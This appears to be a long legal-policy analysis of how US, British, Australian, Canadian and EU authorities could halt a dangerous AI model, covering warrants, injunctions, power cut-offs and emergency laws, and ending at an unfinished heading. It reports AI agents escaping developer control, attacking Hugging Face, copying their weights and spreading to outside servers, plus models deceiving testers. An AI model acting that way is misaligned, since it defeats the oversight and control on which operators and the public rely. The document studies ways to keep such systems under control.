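A botnet is a network of computers that hackers have taken over and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The FBI can't easily ask thousands of owners for permission to clean their machines, so it asks a judge for a warrant.

Before December 2016, a federal magistrate judge could generally authorize searches only in her own district. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge approve remote searches across the country if somebody has used technology to hide where the computers are, or if the FBI is investigating a hacking crime that damaged computers in at least five of the 94 federal districts. Agents must show probable cause and carry out the warrant within 14 days. The rule allows them to "seize or copy" information, and the Justice Department treats deleting malicious software as seizing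 it.

The operation against PlugX shows how this works. Hackers whom the Justice Department linked to the Chinese government had used the program for years to steal files from computers around the world. In September 2023, Sekoia, a French security company, took over an abandoned internet address from which the hackers had controlled one version of PlugX. Infected machines were still contacting that address for instructions. Sekoia found that the program had a command to delete itself, and French authorities organized an international operation to use it.

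The FBI tested the command for removing the PlugX malware to check that it would not damage anything else on a computer or collect the owner's files. In August 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first warrant to use it. Each warrant lasted only a short time, so the government obtained nine, the last of which expired on January 3, 2025. By then the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. It notified the owners through their internet providers.

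The American part took about five months, and nearly 16 months passed between Sekoia's takeover and the last warrant. The FBI can move faster. On April 9, 2021, a judge in Houston authorized the FBI to remove back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of servers running Microsoft's email software, and the Justice Department announced the operation four days later. But Microsoft had disclosed the underlying flaws on March 2, so some of the back doors had been open for more than five weeks.

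PlugX was also easy to remove, since it had a delete command and nobody was defending it. In September 2024 the FBI acted against a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices. Its Chinese operators attacked the servers the FBI was using and tried to move the devices to new servers. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said his staff found the new servers within hours. AI agents able to break into networks might respond in the same way, and faster.

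A warrant against such agents would also raise a legal problem, because a warrant requires a suspected crime and the hacking offense named in Rule 41 requires a person who intended either the damage or the break-in. An AI agent isn't legally a person, and its developer may have intended neither. The problem is smallest before investigators know that an AI agent is responsible. In the four days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, a judge would have had good reason to suspect an ordinary crime. Afterwards, prosecutors would have needed a theory that somebody at OpenAI intended the damage or the break-in, or that someone else had committed a crime.

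### Suing a developer to make it stop

An injunction is a court order that tells someone to do or stop doing something. A judge can fine or jail someone who disobeys one for contempt of court. In an urgent case a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for a similar period.

The Justice Department has used an injunction to stop software that was already running. In April 2011 it sued 13 unnamed people behind Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. A federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the hackers' control servers with its own and send infected American computers a command to stop the program. The command did not delete Coreflood, which started again whenever a computer rebooted, so the government had to keep sending the command. The defendants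 never came to court to object, but an AI developer almost certainly would.

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent safeguards and outside approval (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The motion adds the attack on Hugging Face to a suit he filed in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. It also quotes OpenAI's own people, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans could keep control of them.

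Uthmeier's request is the closest any state is known to have come to asking a court for a halt order, but the statute behind it may be too narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the statute provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state," and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A judge in Highlands County could probably stop the company from offering a product to Floridians. It is less clear that the judge could stop research in California, although Uthmeier could reply that the court has power over the company itself. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models before he filed, so the immediate effect of an order would have been to let a judge decide when training could resume. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a late-October account of the state's campaign,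 mentions the motion but no ruling on it.

On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court, filing Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They must first show that they have the right to sue, because California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs bring a case only if the conduct caused them to lose money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight a practice. That ruling helps the groups, but the companies will surely contest their right to sue.

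### What California asked for

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue under the same law without showing that he lost anything. On November 16 he sued OpenAI under it in the same court, and also for public nuisance, a claim about conduct that harms a whole community. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

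California's suit seeks an order that OpenAI stop violating the law and make sure it tests and develops its models safely, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation. It does not appear to be asking the court to switch off any particular model, and OpenAI could meet these demands while its models kept running.

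The case could still lead to a halt. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks abatement, which means ending a nuisance. A judge who decided that OpenAI's tests endangered the public could forbid that kind of test until the company had fixed its controls. Bonta could ask for such an order before trial. Under a 1983 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, if a government body shows it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could answer that it has already strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

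Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Part of the delay came from trying to find out what had happened. His complaint says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A lawsuit gives him stronger ways to get documents, but those also take months. In an emergency, a state would need to have its evidence and draft motion ready before it went to court.

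### Ordering power plants to run, or data centers to switch off

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the US energy secretary emergency control over the flow of electricity. He can use it during a war, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating or transmission facilities, or fuel or water for power plants, "or other causes." He can then order, without notice or a hearing, temporary connections and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity he thinks will best meet the emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but he can renew it.

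The energy secretary can act within a day. On February 14, 2021, as a winter storm hit Texas, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, asked for permission to run power plants beyond their pollution limits, and the Energy Department granted it the same day.

In late January 2026, during another winter storm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued orders that let grid operators in Texas, the mid-Atlantic states and the Carolinas call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. The aim was to leave more electricity for everyone else. A data center that switches to its own generators takes nothing from the grid, but its computers keep working. The orders show that the government can apply Section 202(c) to data centers, but not that it can use that power to stop their computing.

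A secretary who wanted to stop an AI model would have to rely on the words "or other causes." Government lawyers could argue that an AI system threatening the public is an emergency and that the secretary decides how best to meet it. The argument is weak because every other emergency listed in the section, apart from war, involves a lack of power or of the means to produce it. A federal appeals court wrote in 1978 that the section is aimed at situations in which demand for electricity exceeds supply, and a dangerous model in a well-supplied data center does not create one. The section also mentions requiring deliveries but not forbidding them, so officials would have to argue that sending power elsewhere implies taking it away from somebody.

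Section 215A of the same act, which Congress added in 2015, might apply if the model's work threatened the grid itself. It covers a "grid security emergency," which includes a malicious act using electronic communication that disrupts, or is about to disrupt, systems essential to the grid. Once the president identifies the emergency in writing, the energy secretary may order whatever measures he judges necessary to protect the grid. The order can bind any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure, and it expires after 15 days unless the secretary renews it. No president appears to have used this power.

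If AI agents were breaking into utilities' control systems from a data center in Virginia, Section 215A would be a much better basis for cutting off the building's power than Section 202(c). The developer could dispute whether software acting on its own commits a "malicious" act, or whether a data center is a "user" of critical infrastructure in the sense Congress meant. But a judge who knew that substations had been hacked would probably be reluctant to decide the case on those points. Section 215A would not help against a model that designs pathogens or deceives its testers.

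### The switch that Texas requires

In June 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which regulates electricity users that need 75 megawatts or more, such as large data centers. For sites that connect to the grid after 2025, the utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting the site's power when ERCOT orders emergency blackouts. Before ordering blackouts, ERCOT can tell some large users with backup generators to start them or reduce their demand. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers.

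Under Texas Senate Bill 6, ERCOT decides when there is an emergency, and the local utility cuts the power. They can do this in minutes, far faster than any federal agency can issue an order. But the law applies only during a power shortage and doesn't let ERCOT consider what a data center computes. Officials worried about a model running in Abilene could not use it while the grid had enough power. During a shortage, ERCOT could lawfully cut off the data center, but it would have to restore the power when the shortage ended.

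The law still matters for halting AI because it puts the necessary equipment in place, and a governor or judge with some other legal basis could order the utility to use it. The order would also have to cover the data center's backup generators.

Cutting power works best on a model in training, which needs a very large number of chips in a few places that officials can find. Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said in KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026) that a finished model can run at many data centers around the world, unlike factory machines, which run in one building on one power source. Switching off one center might only slow the service down.

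### What a governor could do in a declared emergency

Many states give their governors very broad powers in a disaster. The California Emergency Services Act is a relevant example because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in the state.

The governor may proclaim a state of emergency when there is a disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property that is likely to be more than any single county can handle. The act's examples include fire, flood, epidemic, cyberterrorism and a sudden and severe energy shortage, and it also covers "other conditions." He must either have a request from local officials or find that local authority can't cope. He can then use all of the state's police power (its general power to protect health and safety) in the affected area, and his orders have the force of law. The emergency lasts until he or the legislature ends it.

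On March 19, 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom used the California Emergency Services Act to order Californians to stay at home, except for essential work. The order took effect immediately and forced many businesses to close. A state appeals court confirmed in 2021 that the act lets a governor make new rules during an emergency as well as suspend existing ones. An order for one company to switch off one AI model would be much less intrusive.

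The act also lets the governor "commandeer or utilize" any private property he thinks necessary, as long as the state pays its reasonable value. He may not commandeer newspapers, news agencies, or radio and television stations, but the exception does not mention data centers or websites. In principle, he could take over a data center in Santa Clara and turn off its machines, but this would be expensive because the state would owe the owner for the building and its chips. An order to stop running the model would probably cost the state little or nothing, since courts mostly rejected compensation claims from businesses that closed during the pandemic.

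California's governor seems, on paper, to have a power that would cover an AI emergency, but the state's November 2026 proposal, as UA.News describes it, treats immediate shutdown as a power that lawmakers still need to create. In September, Newsom had asked state agencies to recommend how to require a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he wants to put "real shutdown authority into law."

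The most likely explanation is that they want a power that works before a disaster. "Extreme peril" would fit agents that were already shutting down hospitals, but it's much less clear that it fits a bad test result from a model that has harmed nobody, which is when a halt would be most useful. The act also gives its powers to the governor, not to a technical agency that could watch the companies and act on its own. Disobeying an emergency order is only a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, although the state could also ask a court for an injunction.

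California's existing AI safety law, SB 53, doesn't fill this gap. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A California Assembly analysis of the pending bill noted that it did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The reports might give the governor grounds for proclaiming an emergency, but they don't give anybody the power to order a halt.

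A California order would also have to reach servers in other states. The governor can't send police to a data center in Texas but can bind a San Francisco company whose engineers could shut down those servers remotely. The company would argue that California was regulating business elsewhere. That argument became weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that affected farmers across the country. A president who wanted the model to keep running might side with the company. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones, though an executive order can't by itself cancel a state statute.

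### Why the federal cybersecurity agency can't order a company to stop

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues emergency directives that closely resemble halt orders. On December 13, 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management program, Orion, CISA told federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and to report by noon the next day that they had done so.

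CISA could do this because federal law lets the secretary of homeland security direct other agencies to protect their own information systems, and the secretary relies on CISA for the work. The law doesn't apply to private companies, states or cities, and it excludes military and intelligence systems. Congress created CISA mainly to advise private companies and share warnings with them. Many companies followed the SolarWinds directive, though none had to.

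If a public AI model became dangerous, CISA could make civilian agencies stop using it within a day. The developer would lose those customers but could keep serving everyone else.

### Agents on a hospital's server

Suppose the agents in the spreading-agent case come from a San Francisco firm, and some are running on a hospital's server in Denver and on rented machines in Germany and Singapore.

If the agents still depend on the firm's servers, a judge or the governor could order the firm to cut them off. The order would matter only if the firm refused to do so voluntarily or wanted legal protection for breaking its contracts with other customers.

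If the agents have copied the weights, the FBI would need a warrant, but first it would need to know where the agents are and how to get in. In the PlugX case, Sekoia had solved both problems before any American judge was involved. The San Francisco firm might be able to help, since it knows how its agents behave and may be able to write a message that makes them stop. Courts have not settled whether a judge could force it to help. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way in.

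The Denver hospital would almost certainly let the FBI in without a warrant, and that may be quicker. Consent also avoids the question of who committed the crime. The warrant is more useful when the FBI can't reach the owners in time, or when the owners don't believe anything is wrong with their machines.

An American warrant would not normally authorize deleting anything in Germany or Singapore, so the FBI would have to ask the police there. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of Emotet, a botnet that other criminals rented to get into their victims' networks. German police sent infected computers an update that would uninstall it, but not until April 25. The operation worked across borders, after investigators had prepared for about two years.

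Powers over electricity would add little. Cutting power to the Denver server would also cut power to the hospital that houses it, and the hospital's emergency generators would start within seconds. The hospital's technicians could unplug the server faster than an official could sign an order.

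## General emergency laws and infrastructure directions in Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU

British ministers can make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament, and Australia's signals-intelligence agency can access a company's computers and disconnect them. On paper, these powers go further than most of those American officials have. But many leading AI models come from American companies, so the British or Australian government may be able to give orders only to a local data center where one of those companies rents space.

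### Britain's emergency regulations

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life, illness, damage to property, and disruption of money, food, water, energy, communications, transport or health services. The event can happen abroad, so ministers could respond to AI agents on servers in Virginia that were shutting down hospitals in Leeds.

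A worrying test result would be a much weaker ground for emergency regulations. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur, and the need for the regulations must be urgent. A model that has only deceived its testers does not obviously threaten serious damage in the near future, though a minister could point out that the act covers situations that "may cause" loss of life.

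In Britain, the King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone. The minister must say what the emergency is and declare that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. A government that had prepared a draft could do this within hours.

Emergency regulations must also be necessary. Ministers can meet this test if they can't find out whether an existing power applies without risking serious delay, or if that power might not work well enough. Doubt about whether a chatbot's answers are exports weakened the June order against Anthropic in the United States, but similar doubt about an existing British law would help ministers justify emergency regulations.

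Britain's emergency regulations can contain almost anything that Parliament could put in an act. They can forbid particular activities, let officials give oral orders, and allow the government to confiscate or destroy property with or without compensation. A minister could therefore order a data center to stop running a model and the holder of its weights to delete them. American officials would struggle to justify either order under IEEPA or the DPA. Ministers may not use the regulations to conscript people, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act.

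Anyone who disobeys faces up to three months in prison and a fine, which would do little to deter a large AI company. Ministers could rely less on punishment by giving police or engineers the power to enter a building and switch off the machines.

A minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both the House of Commons and the House of Lords approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. If either house is in recess, it must meet within five days.

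A developer or data center could ask the High Court to review the regulations. British courts can strike down emergency regulations that breach human rights, although they can't strike down an act of Parliament. When writing the regulations, ministers must consider the importance of courts being able to hear challenges to them.

No British government is known to have used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers instead closed businesses under a 1984 public health law, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week. A government facing an AI emergency might also prefer a new law if it had a few days to pass one.

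### Suspending a communications provider

Section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003* lets a British secretary of state (a senior cabinet minister) require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a provider to suspend or restrict its service. The minister does not have to declare an emergency, but must have reasonable grounds to believe the action is necessary to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, or in the interests of national security.

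The order does not need Parliament's approval and lasts indefinitely unless it sets an end date. The provider can make its case to Ofcom only after the order is made. Ofcom can require the provider to compensate its customers, so a minister can halt a service without the government paying for the disruption. A provider that keeps operating commits a crime. Providers can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, but would need interim relief to resume service before a ruling.

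Section 132 applies to companies that provide communications networks, communications services or "associated facilities." A developer whose AI system answers questions over the internet is probably none of these, because it supplies content, which the act distinguishes from carrying signals.

A data center is a closer case, because associated facilities include those that make it possible to offer other services over a network. Government lawyers could argue that this covers a building full of servers running a chatbot. The operator could reply that the European rules behind the definition gave examples such as masts, ducts and wiring, and that a definition covering every server would make Ofcom the regulator of most British offices. The developer and its host probably have the better argument, as with the American dispute over "wire facilities."

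Section 132 clearly covers internet providers, and it lets a minister restrict one without shutting it down completely. Ofcom could forbid a provider to carry traffic to and from a particular AI service's addresses while leaving other traffic alone. It would need to give this direction to each large provider, and users could get around the block by connecting through another country.

### The unfinished cyber bill

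The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let British ministers give data centers directions for national-security reasons, but it had not become law by late October 2026. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government introduced it in November 2025, the Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, and a Lords committee began examining it on September 1. The government was still proposing amendments in the second half of October.

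Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centers a regulated essential service, supervised by Ofcom. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the threshold at 1 megawatt of computing load, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the center only for its own work. The bill would cover foreign operators that provide the service in the UK, so it would probably cover a large center that an American company runs near London.

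Part 4 of the bill would let a secretary of state give directions to regulated companies. The version in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) also includes inspections, penalties and requirements to keep a direction secret. These directions are mainly meant to protect a company's own systems. A minister would therefore have a stronger legal case for giving one if hackers or AI agents had broken into a data center than if its machines were working normally and running a model that worried the government.

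In September the government proposed a wider power over the technology that important organizations buy (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). If a minister thought that an organization's use of a supplier's product could threaten national security, the minister could order the organization to stop using, remove or disable the product, whether or not the supplier was British.

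The power would cover only organizations that ministers had named or described in regulations approved by both houses, with a faster procedure for urgent cases. The minister would have to find the order necessary and proportionate. The minister would normally consult the customer and the supplier first, but could skip this for national security reasons.

Under this British proposal, a minister could order a power company to stop using an American AI model in its control systems. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, can give such orders only to federal agencies. But the British power would still cut off only selected customers, and the supplier could go on serving everyone else.

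Parliament might not see every direction. In a letter of February 19, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), a minister promised that the government would normally give Parliament copies. When national security prevented this, the government might let members read a direction in a private room or brief opposition spokespeople. Ministers might well keep secret an order to halt a model that the public had never heard of, though a secret halt of a popular chatbot is hard to imagine.

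Some MPs wanted the bill to mention AI emergencies directly. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause that would have allowed "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or the AI systems in them. The clause is reproduced in *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and backed the proposal. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported it. Data centers would have had to install the necessary equipment and practice using it, and the government would have had to give them as much notice as possible so that they could go to the High Court.

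The Commons passed the bill in June, apparently without Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net," according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The Lords debated AI amendments in committee, as Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes, but the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

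The British government rejected an AI "kill switch" on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same model was available or being developed elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a fair point about a chatbot that runs mostly in the United States, but it is much less convincing when the danger comes from machines in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, gave the example of hackers using British data centers for cyberattacks, which switching off the machines would stop.

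Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported a related objection that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. A government that switches off a foreign model still has to replace it, especially if hospitals or banks depend on it.

In early September, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that UK ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. On October 19 the government proposed an amendment meant to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment would need further regulations to take effect.

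*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticizes a new government clause, apparently the same one, for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. An inspection would not itself halt a model, but its findings could give ministers the evidence they need to use the 2004 act.

### Australia's three levels of intervention

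Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has the most detailed powers of the four. Parliament added the relevant part in 2021 to deal with serious cyberattacks and widened it in 2024 to cover other incidents.

The home affairs minister must first be satisfied that an incident affecting a critical infrastructure asset, such as a power grid or a large hospital, has happened, is happening or is imminent. The minister must also be satisfied that there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security, and that no existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could deal with the incident in a practical and effective way.

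The minister can then authorize the head of the Department of Home Affairs to use one of three powers.

| Power | What it allows | What the minister must also find or obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Information direction | Make a company provide information about the incident | The information is likely to help with an effective response |
| Action direction | Make a company do something or stop doing it | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
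| Intervention request | Ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence agency, to act on the computers itself | An action direction would not work; the prime minister and the defense minister agree |

Before authorizing an action direction or an intervention, the minister must consult the company, unless the delay would make the response less effective. An authorization lasts up to 20 days, after which the minister can issue another. Disobeying an action direction can lead to two years in prison. A company that complies in good faith is protected from claims for damages.

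If the minister authorizes an intervention, the Australian Signals Directorate can access a computer, install software, change or delete data, disconnect the machine from its network or remove it. The process involves ministers but no judge, whereas the FBI needs a judge's warrant to do anything similar.

Courts can review the decision afterward. Parliament excluded these powers from the main Australian statute on judicial review, which would have given the company an easier way to challenge the decision and a right to reasons. The company can still go to the High Court, whose power to review the acts of federal officials comes from the constitution. It would probably have to show that the minister exceeded the powers granted by Parliament, not just that the decision was unwise.

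These powers fit the spreading-agent case better than anything in the other jurisdictions. If AI agents on rented servers in Sydney were attacking a water utility in Perth, the department could order the Sydney hosting company to disconnect the servers. The utility is a critical asset, and the minister can also authorize orders to companies in related sectors, including commercial data storage and processing. If the company couldn't or wouldn't comply, the Signals Directorate could disconnect the servers. Nobody would have to identify a criminal, which might be impossible if the agents were acting on their own.

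An OpenAI agent has already appeared on an Australian Medicare portal, so officials there have some reason to consider such cases. But the law is of little use until an incident is at least imminent. If a model in a Melbourne data center failed a safety test but had not attacked or endangered any infrastructure, the minister would have no basis for giving an order.

### Canada's nine-day emergency and the four years of litigation

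Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 lets the cabinet declare a national emergency, but only when the country can't deal effectively with the situation under any other Canadian law. The situation must also be urgent, critical and temporary. It must either seriously endanger Canadians in a way that a province can't handle or seriously threaten the country's sovereignty and security. The Act has no equivalent of the British rule that doubt about existing powers can justify using emergency ones.

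The cabinet must also choose one of four kinds of emergency, each with its own powers:

- *Public welfare* covers natural disasters, disease, accidents and pollution. The cabinet can requisition property, control its use and regulate essential services. The declaration lasts up to 90 days.
- *Public order* covers threats to Canada's security, as defined in the law governing its intelligence service. The cabinet can forbid the use of particular property, take control of public utilities and services, and order people to provide essential services. It lasts up to 30 days.
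- *International* emergencies involve intimidation, coercion or serious force between countries, and last up to 60 days.
- *War* emergencies last up to 120 days.

An AI system's escape from its developer's control might count as an accident. The government could then use the public welfare powers to take over a data center or decide how its machines were used. If agents were attacking Canadian companies, the cabinet might prefer to declare a public order emergency, but the definition of a security threat mainly covers spying, sabotage, foreign interference and politically motivated violence. Attacks by an agent without political aims would be hard to fit into that definition unless a court accepted them as sabotage.

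Orders take effect at once. The government must ask Parliament within seven sitting days to confirm the declaration, and either house can vote it down. People who lose money because of the measures are entitled to reasonable compensation, so the government might have to pay a data center for lost business.

Canada has used the Emergencies Act once. In early 2022, truck drivers and other protesters against pandemic rules blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's cabinet declared a public order emergency on February 14, banned certain gatherings and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on February 21 by 185 votes to 151. The government ended the emergency two days later, before the Senate voted.

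Canada's Emergencies Act requires an official inquiry after every emergency declared under it. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry into the 2022 emergency, concluded with some reluctance in February 2023 that the government had met the legal test.

On January 23, 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Police had cleared some of the blockades using ordinary laws, which weakened the government's claim that no other law was sufficient. Mosley admitted that he might have made the same decision had he been in the cabinet at the time. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his main conclusions in January 2026.

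The first ruling came 23 months after the emergency ended, and the appeal took almost two more years. A developer with a good case against a Canadian halt order might therefore not win until long after the order had expired, unless it obtained interim relief. It might still recover money, but the halt would have lasted as long as the government wanted.

The rulings could make a future cabinet more careful about declaring an AI emergency. Before acting, its lawyers would have to collect evidence and explain why criminal law, provincial powers and a court injunction were not enough. This might delay the order by a few days if officials had not prepared in advance. It would be easier to show that these alternatives were inadequate for fast-moving AI agents than for trucks that had been parked in Ottawa for two weeks.

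### What the European Union can order

The European Union's main emergency provision is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets the Council, made up of ministers from the member countries, adopt measures appropriate to the economic situation, especially when there are severe difficulties in supplying certain products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose the measure. The Council can then pass it by a qualified majority, which requires a large share of countries and population but not unanimity, and the European Parliament does not vote.

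In 2022 the Council used Article 122 to ask countries to cut their gas consumption after Russia reduced supplies. The Commission proposed the rule on July 20, and the Council adopted it 16 days later, on August 5. In December 2025 the Council used the article to stop Russian central-bank assets held in Europe from going back to Russia. The 2025 measure is a more useful precedent for halting an AI system because it directly prohibited the companies holding the assets from returning them.

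A rule against running a dangerous model would be easiest to justify under Article 122 if AI agents were disrupting banks, ports or power supplies, because those are economic problems even if the cause is technical. If the fear was that a model could help make a pathogen, the Commission would have to explain how that related to the economic situation. A developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the measure and suspend it in the meantime. The European Parliament, which has already sued over the Council's use of Article 122 for defense loans, might also object.

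The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is less useful for halting an AI system than its name suggests. It has applied since May 29, 2026, and was written after countries closed borders and held back medical supplies during the pandemic. In a crisis that seriously disrupts trade inside the EU, the Council can activate an emergency mode for up to six months. The Commission can then collect information from companies and ask them to prioritize orders for crisis-relevant goods.

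Like the American DPA, the European act aims to keep supplies moving, but its powers are weaker. It has no equivalent of the DPA's broad power to allocate facilities, and its priority requests do not cover semiconductors. It also limits how far member countries may restrict trade in a crisis. A country that banned an AI service would have to show that the ban was justified and proportionate.

The Commission's ordinary power under the EU's AI Act may be more useful than either emergency law. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The act calls this a request, but refusing can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.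 The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. The power covers models on the European market, so it probably would not stop a developer from using a model only internally.

EU member countries remain responsible for their own national security and can act without waiting for EU institutions. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, took action against ChatGPT in 2023 under data-protection law.

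### When officials can reach only the data center

In a hypothetical case, a San Francisco company offers a public model worldwide and runs part of the service in a rented data center outside London. British officials learn that criminals are using the model to attack hospitals. The company refuses to withdraw it, and the US government does not want to intervene.

A minister could make emergency regulations and order the data center to stop running the model, and the operator would probably obey within hours. But the developer could send its British customers' questions to servers in Ireland or Virginia instead, as many services do automatically when a data center fails. Customers might notice slightly slower answers or no difference, and the criminals could continue.

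The same thing would happen in Sydney, Toronto or Frankfurt, but under different laws. Australia's minister could give the order if the attacks on hospitals met the act's test. Canada's cabinet would first have to declare a national emergency and explain why other laws were inadequate. The EU would need time to pass a measure under Article 122, so German authorities would probably act sooner under their own law.

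Control over the building would matter more if the company was using it to train a model than to answer customers' questions, because a training run is much harder to move. The company could still copy the partly trained weights abroad and continue there, if it had enough chips available. To prevent this, a minister would have to order the operator to stop the computers, cut the network connection and lock up the stored copies at the same time. British emergency regulations could cover all three steps.

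A developer's nationality also matters less when the company has important staff or offices in the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so ministers could give orders to its British employees and not only to a landlord. An order to an American company with a small London sales office would be mostly symbolic, because the people who could switch off the model would be in California.

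The EU can put more pressure on a foreign developer than Britain, Canada or Australia can, because the Commission can threaten a fine based on worldwide revenue. A company that sells to European customers may withdraw a model from Europe rather than pay, but it would not have to stop the model in the United States. The Commission would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no income or assets in Europe.

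A government that couldn't persuade the developer would therefore have to act through the internet providers that connect its residents to the service, rather than at the data center. Section 132 already allows this in Britain, and an order could take effect without Parliament's approval. The order would keep most ordinary users in Britain from reaching the model, but it would not stop criminals abroad from using the model against British hospitals.

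## Orders that block an AI service inside one country

A government that can't make a foreign developer switch off a model can still try to stop its own residents from using it. Such a block leaves the model running for people in other countries. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia have each blocked a chatbot. They relied on data-protection law and rules about online content, not on emergency statutes. France, India and China have broader emergency powers that officials could use against an AI service, and France used its powers against TikTok in 2024.

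### How a country blocks a service

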